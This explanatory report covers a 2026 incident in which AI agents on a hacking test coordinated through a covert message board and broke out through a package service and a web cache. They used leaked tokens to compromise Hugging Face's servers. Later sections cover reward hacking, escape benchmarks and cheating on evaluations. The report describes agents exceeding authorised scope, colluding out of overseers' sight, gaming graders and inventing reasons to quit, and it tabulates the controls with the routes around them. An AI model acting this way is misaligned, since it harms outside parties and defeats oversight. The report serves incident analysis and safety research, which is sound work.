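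Agents did occasionally use the board to hold one another back. One agent that had gained access to somebody's email account asked the others whether it should write to a researcher for access to private data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. Such restraint is fragile if the agents are copies of one model. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour prompted by what agents read may be correlated across copies. If so, an argument that persuades one agent to cheat could also persuade the agents that might otherwise object.

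## How did these kinds of access combine in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

To attack Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had to run code, reach the internet, find other people's access keys and tell each other what they had learned. OpenAI intended to let them run code and install software. The agents worked out how to do the rest over about two months, in training runs and tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

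### What the agents started with

Each agent worked in its own container. Depending on the task, it had a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The containers could not contact public software registries directly. They got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many of the containers used the same Artifactory login. Some could also read web pages through a cache with central rules about what agents could fetch.

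OpenAI describes this as a balance between security and usefulness, based on the threats it knew about at the time. During hacking tests, it also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do.

### From blocked tasks to administrator rights

The first message board grew out of a blocked task on 8 May, when an agent in training needed files from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to get them through the package service using server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. On 12 May, an agent wrote the first note asking for a missing file, a protein database. The next day, another agent that needed the same file had access to the web cache and searched Hugging Face using a token that a user had exposed online. In less than a week, agents had tried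 to get online through the package service, used it to send messages, and used someone else's Hugging Face token, and all three methods reappeared in July.

By 26 May, the request forgery worked, partly because agents had shared information through their notes. On the same day, agents on an unrelated task reached Hugging Face through the web cache. They found six exposed tokens, created a repository, set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a web search through it. This was transitive access through a permitted website, and it did not depend on the package service. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode contributed to the July attack.

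On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test made themselves administrators of the package service by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. They created their own administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the service. They had started with permission to install software and now controlled a service that many other agents relied on.

### Two days of repairs

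The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised account and the plug-ins, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a clean copy online on 6 July. They also stopped giving new tasks the shared login, blocked the flawed functions and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

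Agents could still connect to the package service, which could still connect to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), when the new service had been running for just under two days, an agent reached the public bug-tracking page of a software project.

The message board returned later that day. OpenAI puts its return at 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The two times probably refer to different events, because the agent that started the board spent about seven hours testing whether it could create folders before it used a folder name as a message. The agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared login had not prevented this.

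### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so it got online through the package service instead. Other agents took over the unprotected application on Modal after one of them posted a method on the board. From there they could run scripts and send types of requests that the package service did not support. Agents also found a leaked login for another company's storage service and used the account to store files and stolen keys.

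On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The tokens allowed file uploads. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its internal files, including passwords for the company's systems. Other agents copied the method, and at about 16:00 one of them got a server to run its commands.

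In under 13 hours, the agents then went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

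### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals detected the attack. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the security team had noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports his view that so much parallel activity quickly ruled out an ordinary human attacker.

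The company published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines instead.

Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July. The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It recovered many of them from logs on an outside machine the agents were using, so the total also includes preparation before the break-in.

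Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models, applications or software packages. Wolf said the agents stole no critical information. They had also taken source code and working passwords, so this can be true only if "critical" has a narrow meaning.

### The controls and the routes around them

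OpenAI had several controls in place, and each of the technical ones worked against some attempts. This table shows how agents got around them.

| Control | Purpose | Route around it | What OpenAI changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Keep agents off outside websites | Request forgery through the package service | Fixed known flaws in early July; from 20 July, blocked all outbound traffic at first and later removed the service |
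| Web cache with central rules | Limit which sites agents could use | Relay program on a permitted site | Cut private links to the cache; now limits high-risk tasks to specific approved uses |
| Separate containers | Keep agents' runs apart | Notes in shared files, then in folder names | Withdrew the shared login in early July; disabled 311 repositories used for messages on 20 July |
| Limited rights on the package service | Stop agents from changing the service | Flaws in issuing access tokens and processing packages | Blocked the flawed functions, rebuilt the service and reported the flaws |
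| Virtual machine around the sandbox | Protect the wider system from agents' code | Gaining root privileges | Required a stricter type of virtual machine for all such research tasks |
| Security alerts | Let staff stop harmful activity | None needed, because staff let the test continue in June | Added automatic monitoring of models' reasoning; staff should now pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

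The early July repairs fixed particular flaws, while the changes after 20 July removed whole connections. JFrog has since released a new version of its software, and the release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026). Fixing only the flaw the agents used in June would have left others for them to find.

### Which access could OpenAI have removed?

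Nobody has repeated the test with one kind of access taken away, so the answer has to be inferred from the records.

The agents needed to run code at every stage, from probing the package service to attacking Hugging Face's servers. Removing the shell would almost certainly have prevented the attack, but it would also have made the test impossible, because agents in ExploitGym have to write and run working exploits.

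Cutting the agents' connection to the package service would probably have been the best way to prevent the incident, because the service gave them their route to the internet and hosted their message board. OpenAI could have installed the necessary software in advance and cut the connection before the test began. The agent that gained root access on 9 July couldn't get online directly even after breaking out of its sandbox, which supports this view, though it might have found another route with more time. If these tasks had access to the web cache, OpenAI would have had to remove that too, because agents had used it in May to set up an outside relay.

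Removing only the message board would probably have made the attack smaller and slower, but not impossible. An agent reached the internet about 16 hours before the earliest date for the new board. A single agent also found the Hugging Face tokens and got a server to disclose its files, so one capable agent could have carried out much of the attack alone. But that agent began looking for tokens in response to a request on the board, and a different agent ran commands on the servers after the first method had spread. Without the board, each agent would have had to find the tokens and the method for itself.

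The attack also depended on users outside OpenAI who had carelessly left working tokens in public. The agents needed an account with upload rights to plant the malicious dataset. They tried to create accounts, but OpenAI has seen no successful attempt. Without these tokens, the attack would probably have stalled on 10 July, at least until the agents found another way in.

### The missed warnings

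OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network for open connections. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

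OpenAI does not say why they gave this advice. Perhaps the activity looked normal, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. After the crash on 4 July, the staff had clear evidence that agents had taken over the package service, but they treated it as an ordinary security breach, fixing the software and changing the credentials. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. The staff who investigated the June alert had already found the board, but that information had not reached those leaders.

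Stopping that one test on 27 June probably would not have prevented the July attack. Even when OpenAI replaced the whole package service and paused its hacking tests a week later, agents were back online within two days. A better response to the June warning would have been to ask why agents on separate tasks were working together, and to keep the tests paused until the agents could no longer do so.

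OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems triggered an alert. Some of these agents, running on a different model, had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to gain administrator access again. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

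In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, claiming that it had ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the state attorney general argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had knowingly run dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. OpenAI may contest these allegations.

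OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The result is harder to call unexpected because agents had already combined a blocked task, a shared service and exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. But OpenAI pieced together much of this history after the attack, so it shows what the company could have discovered in May and June but is only a partial guide to what its staff knew at the time.

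### Were the agents looking for answers?

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research disagree. They say the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (statement quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The strongest argument for METR and Redwood's view is that the agents could already calculate their own flags, so a stolen list would not have helped them. The agents expected a further check, and to pass it they needed either a convincing solution or a way to fool the scorer.

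Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 also sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 sought useful credentials or infrastructure more generally. When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

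These figures support METR and Redwood's account, but not strongly enough to dismiss OpenAI's. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might both contain a solution and show how the grader had treated it. The search for Hugging Face credentials began with such records. The board's founder had found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and asked whether anyone could access it.

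Hugging Face also concluded that the attackers wanted answers to a security test, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. It could see the agents searching for and downloading test material, but it did not have their written reasoning, so its conclusion adds little evidence about their motive. OpenAI did have that reasoning. Its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and now thinks it happened because models used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, an explanation that fits either motive.

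Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the agents wanted. According to OpenAI's technical report, they achieved their objectives, and they did download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. But if they wanted to fool the scorer, they failed. Wijk and colleagues found no general method for doing so by 13 July, and think the lack of useful results was one reason interest in Hugging Face fell.

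The agents' motive also affects which precautions would have helped. If they wanted solutions, keeping test material off Hugging Face would have removed their main reason to attack it. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they might have attacked any site they thought could hold its code. OpenAI could have told them that the grader checked only the flag, but then they would have submitted the flags they had calculated.

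Neither account suggests that the agents thought the attack was part of their task. They had instructions to use only one specified weakness, although Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues sampled 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of the test. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part.

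The scoring may have given them little reason to hold back. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If success is worth 1 point, failure is worth 0 and cheating works with probability p, then on a task the agent cannot solve:

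expected score from admitting failure = 0

expected score from cheating = p

Cheating therefore has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of working. If the grader took away c points for being caught, the expected score from cheating would be p − (1 − p)c, which would fall below zero once c exceeded p/(1 − p). For a cheat with a 10% chance of success, a penalty of 0.12 points would be enough.

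Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one cause of the agents' behaviour. This is plausible, but the July test's scoring did not train the models, so it could have influenced them only if they reasoned about their likely score or if earlier training with similar rules had made cheating a habit.

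## When do agents go looking for unintended routes?

Many agents never look for unintended routes to reward, even when those routes exist. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July 2026, but only about 1,200 joined the message board. The package service made the board possible, but it doesn't explain why those agents went looking. The most likely causes are tasks they could not solve as intended, long running times, and earlier training that had rewarded probing.

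### Blocked tasks

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built 898 tasks from real security flaws, 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission, and use it to retrieve a flag. In the published version of the test, a second agent reads the record of each run and rejects the run if the attack used a different flaw.

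A flaw that makes a program misbehave doesn't always let an attacker take control. Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every task, and they warn that some tasks may be impossible. When OpenAI checked its own results, it found 198 tasks that no model had solved in many attempts. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

93% / 22% ≈ 4.2

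Unsolved tasks came up 4.2 times as often as their share of the test would predict. The contrast with solved tasks is greater, because the other 700 tasks supplied only 7% of those discussed. Per task, the ratio is

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The figures count tasks, not agents, so they don't show that an agent with an unsolved task had a 93% chance of joining the board, or was 47 times as likely to join as other agents. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, only 27% of the group would have joined. Agents with solvable tasks could also have finished before they found the board, or had nothing to ask when they did.

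The unsolved tasks are also not the same set as the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible with the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that remained unsolved. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent used, so its models may have solved some of the impossible tasks by other means.

The task influences where a stuck agent looks. An agent trying to attack a known program often considers downloading another version of it or finding published instructions, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents turned to the package service for both.

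Models respond differently to a blocked task. In the published ExploitGym runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the specified flaw unusable. Other agents judged the same but then searched the program for new flaws. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the specified flaw for only 120 of them. Blocked tasks explain only some of the other 90, because agents more often came across a better flaw while studying the specified one.

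Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. But in simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into another party's system, in 33% of runs. A model that respects limits on one kind of blocked task may therefore ignore them on another. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another model adapted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour.

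### Long persistence

In the July tests, OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its customers get. It found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more forbidden methods as time went on.

Agents that work for longer have more time to find the board, so the link between reasoning effort and joining it does not show that agents become more willing to cheat as they work. If an agent had a constant 2% chance of finding the board in each hour, it would have about a 10% chance of finding it within 5 hours and a 64% chance within 50, even if its willingness to cheat never changed.

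Timing also matters because the board was busiest on 11 July, three days after it began, when an agent with a large budget was more likely to still be running than one with a small budget.

Task difficulty can also distort the comparison, because an agent that solves its task stops using tokens. If researchers group agents by the tokens they used, the high-use group will contain more agents with unsolvable tasks. Grouping them by the token limit set in advance avoids this, as long as each group gets the same tasks.

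The choice of model is another possible confounder. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI ran the research model at high effort more often, part of the apparent effect of effort may come from that training. A cleaner test would give one model the same tasks under several limits and count how many agents start probing in each hour of work.

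In the run that Anthropic studied most closely from one of its real incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions attacking its assigned simulated target. It looked further and found a real company only after those attacks had failed. A limit of 1,500 actions would have ended the run before Claude attacked the company.

A time limit can also cut off honest work. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's usual two-hour limit to six hours, Claude Mythos Preview kept finding valid solutions well after the second hour. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 tasks solved, so the remaining time brought almost no benefit and still gave it a chance to go out of scope.

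### Past reward for probing

An agent may look for unintended routes because doing so has earned reward before. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from a training run behind its research model and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure rose over the part of the run it examined. Some of this probing earned positive rewards, as when an agent gave itself root access to change the time on a post. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it hard to guarantee that every task in a very large run can be solved as intended.

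Blocked tasks are especially good at teaching this habit. Some training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt with the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across attempts at the same task. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model attempts a blocked task eight times. Seven honest attempts earn 0, and one attempt that probes the environment earns 1. The average reward is 1/8, so the probing attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and each honest attempt has −1/8, and training makes the model more likely to probe and less likely to work honestly.

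On an easy task, six honest attempts and one probing attempt might succeed while the eighth attempt fails. The average reward is then 7/8, so the probing attempt has an advantage of only 1/8. Training reinforces the same trick seven times as strongly on the blocked task, because no honest attempt succeeds there.

This mechanism fits OpenAI's trend, but growing skill or a larger share of faulty tasks late in the run could also explain it.

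Experiments that train models to cheat give better evidence about the effects of reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training a company uses for its commercial models. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers trained models on coding tasks with graders that could be tricked, included hints about the tricks in the instructions, and then tested the models in other situations.

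The models that learned to trick the graders also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow bad behaviour produces broader ones.

When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, models still learned to hack but did not become misaligned more broadly. This result suggests that the harm comes partly from what a model learns about rule-breaking in general, and not only from the specific hack.

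Jose and Stastny found a similar pattern in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems that, like those in ImpossibleBench, only a hack could pass. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up doing so almost every time. The researchers then put the models from all the runs in scenarios where they could, for example, use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model had learned to hack.

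Inoculation prompting worked in the researchers' experiments, but they note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit. Before reinforcement learning began, they also tried to change the model's view of hacking by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

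These studies show that learned hacks can affect behaviour in other settings, but they don't measure whether a model searches for new routes through its environment. A later Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring this, using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The task had no honest solution, and the agent could get the flag only by repeating the main steps of the real attack. Notes from other agents explained how to do it, and Anthropic kept each step easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

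A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. All of them faced the same blocked task, so the block alone was not enough to cause an attack. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an Opus model to seek reward and likewise report that the checkpoint they started from never made unauthorised cyberattacks. This is further evidence that the reward hacking itself changed the model's behaviour.

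Ordinary training may not have as large an effect, because this variant learned in environments chosen to encourage hacking. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its production models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others, but it has not confirmed this.

### When removing a tool starts the search

Withholding a tool closes the routes that depend on it but also blocks any task that needs it. This happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when agents received tasks that depended on online files but lacked the access they needed. Withholding tools to reduce reward hacking can therefore give agents a reason to look for other routes.

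Suppose agents with internet access copy published answers in 100 of a training run's 10,000 rollouts. The developer cuts the connection, which stops the copying. But 200 of the rollouts needed the internet for honest work, and agents now probe their sandbox in 60% of those, or 120 rollouts. There are now 120 attempts to get past a barrier instead of 100 copied answers, and the attempts may do more damage. If only 20 rollouts had needed the internet, the same rate would have produced 12 attempts, and cutting the connection would look much better.

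The number of probing attempts may also grow. If some succeed and the grader accepts the results, training will reinforce probing, and the 60% rate may rise.

### Supplying the tool, dropping the task or rewarding an honest report

The developer can supply what the task needs. If only one file is missing, putting it in the sandbox adds far fewer unintended routes than opening an internet connection. This doesn't help with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, because no tool can exploit the flaws in them. Agents can also go out of scope when they have everything they need, as they did in some runs of AISI's July exercises.

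Dropping blocked tasks removes the reason to search for unintended routes without giving agents more access, but developers may struggle to tell a blocked task from a hard one. In the ExploitGym runs that Wang and colleagues published, all the models together solved 239 tasks, so a developer who dropped the rest would have lost 659. OpenAI later counted 700 solved tasks, which implies that models eventually solved at least 461 of those 659. Some of these solutions may have used the wrong flaw, but the developer would probably still have thrown away many valid tasks. Hard tasks are also the most useful for finding the limits of a model's ability.

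Keeping only tasks with a known solution is safer, although the hardest tasks may not have one. Even a task with a known solution can become blocked during a run. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort. The abort command didn't work because of a mistake in the harness settings.

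The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it explored its surroundings, found a machine belonging to an outside party and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials and read one person's private information. A working way to stop might have prevented all of this, though a single run can't show how often it would prevent such behavior.

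ImpossibleBench gives broader evidence that models cheat less when they have an honest alternative. GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could flag a task for a human, though the experiment did not train them to use this option. OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures, which could make them more likely to use such an option.

Paying for reports of failure creates a new way to earn reward without doing the work. Let a be the reward for reporting failure, where a full success is worth 1. If honest work has failed and a cheat would succeed with probability q, reporting has the higher expected reward when

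a > q

But a high value of a also makes it more attractive to quit before trying. Let s be the chance that honest work succeeds, and e its cost, for example a deduction for using many tokens. Working first and reporting failure only if necessary has the higher expected reward when

s(1 − a) > e

A reward of 0.2 makes reporting better than a cheat with a 10% chance of success. But on a hard task with a 5% chance of honest success, the left side of the second condition is only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the effort required outweighs that, the agent does better by quitting at once.

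Models already sometimes give up too soon. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, it found that the model had made up an excuse to give up in 18.6% of the flagged episodes. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and declared it impossible anyway. Such episodes made up less than 1% of the training, but a reward for reporting failure could make them more common.

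To discourage false reports, a developer could include some tasks it knows are blocked and reward a report of failure only on those tasks. An agent would then gain nothing by giving up on a solvable task. But an honest report would also earn nothing if the developer hadn't noticed that a task was blocked, as happened with OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May.

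## Do more capable models hack more?

More capable models are better at finding exploits, but they don't necessarily use them more often. How often a model hacks depends on two probabilities:

P(hack) = P(find) × P(use | find)

A model's hacking rate is the chance that it finds a working exploit during a rollout multiplied by its propensity to use an exploit it has found. If an older model finds an exploit in 10% of rollouts and uses it in 50% of those cases, it hacks in 5% of rollouts. A newer model that finds an exploit in 60% of rollouts but uses it in only 5% of those cases hacks in 3% of rollouts. With the older model's propensity, the newer model would hack in 30%.

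Greater capability raises the first factor because finding an exploit takes much the same skills as ordinary debugging, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing guesses about it. A developer can't easily train these skills away without making the model worse at its job. Rewarding hacks during training raises the second factor, while penalising them or teaching the model to respect limits can lower it.

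Capability and propensity are not completely separate. A model usually has to look for an exploit before it can find one, and whether it looks depends partly on its propensity to hack. Capability also affects propensity, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat on it. A more capable model may therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks, at least until the developer switches to harder ones.

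### The ability to break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get out of a container. In each of 18 tasks, the agent had a shell inside the container and had to read a file on the machine outside it. The researchers gave each setup a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an old flaw in the operating system. They told the agent to escape but didn't tell it how. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that got out was still in a sandbox.

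GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%. None of these models solved a task from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task. It crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs.

Some of this progress came from letting the newer models use 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the earlier ones. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Escaping once in five attempts is also easier than escaping every time.

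Some agents also received a hint that named the weakness, which separates the ability to find it from the ability to exploit it. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, so finding the weakness was the main obstacle early in a run. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Its score may also partly reflect reluctance, although the test was supposed to measure ability. In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it ran out of tokens in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs also contained language that resembled a refusal.

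More recent tests have no planted weakness. AISI's Zero Energy simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company, and the agent has to take control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

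The network had automatic defences but no security staff, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router settings let them reach internal services directly, so this measure of skill includes an unintended shortcut. Marchand and colleagues had a similar problem when models found four ways out of their containers that the researchers had not planned.

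The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware in which it has planted no weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. OpenAI says that during one of its own tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

In all these tests, the model is told to attack something, so the results show what it can find when it has permission to look. They matter most for exploits that require getting past a barrier, such as tampering with a grader in another container. Many reward hacks don't require that skill. When the answer key is in the agent's working folder, almost any current model can find it, so models differ mostly in whether they look for it and use it.

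### How cheating distorted GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
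|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

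When METR excluded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several especially informative long tasks, which means that Sol had tried to cheat in every run of those tasks. Long tasks are also where honest work is least likely to succeed.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. But it judged from other evidence that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. Training may therefore explain more of the cheating than capability does. METR adds that its prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

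AISI's hacking exercises showed no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, although it was the one that had escaped from every type of container. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% of runs. Its more capable successor Sol tried to cheat in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Chance could explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, since with 475 independent runs the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate would be about ±3 percentage points. AISI concludes that training methods strongly influence how often models cheat.

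### Planting loopholes in games

Researchers can separate the two factors more easily if they know exactly which exploits exist. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in 21 text games, including the word-guessing game Wordle, Sudoku and several negotiations. Besides the normal moves, the agent could use a small simulated file system. The researchers put one or more of four kinds of loophole in it:

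- a hidden file with the answer
- the game's source code, which contained a bug the agent could exploit
- a file with the opponent's private instructions
- a file that let the agent insert text into what the opponent read

Every move and file operation passed through the researchers' software, which recorded a hack whenever the agent used a planted loophole. In Wordle, for example, the software accepted guesses that were too short and filled in the missing letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess could reveal the other four.

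The table shows how often eight of the 12 models used each loophole in a series of three games. The last column gives each model's win rate in the games where it did not hack, as a rough measure of skill.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug | Read opponent's instructions | Insert text | Average | Win rate in games without a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
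| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 39.6% |

The results show little evidence that better players hacked more. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.33, but it drops to 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. Twelve models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

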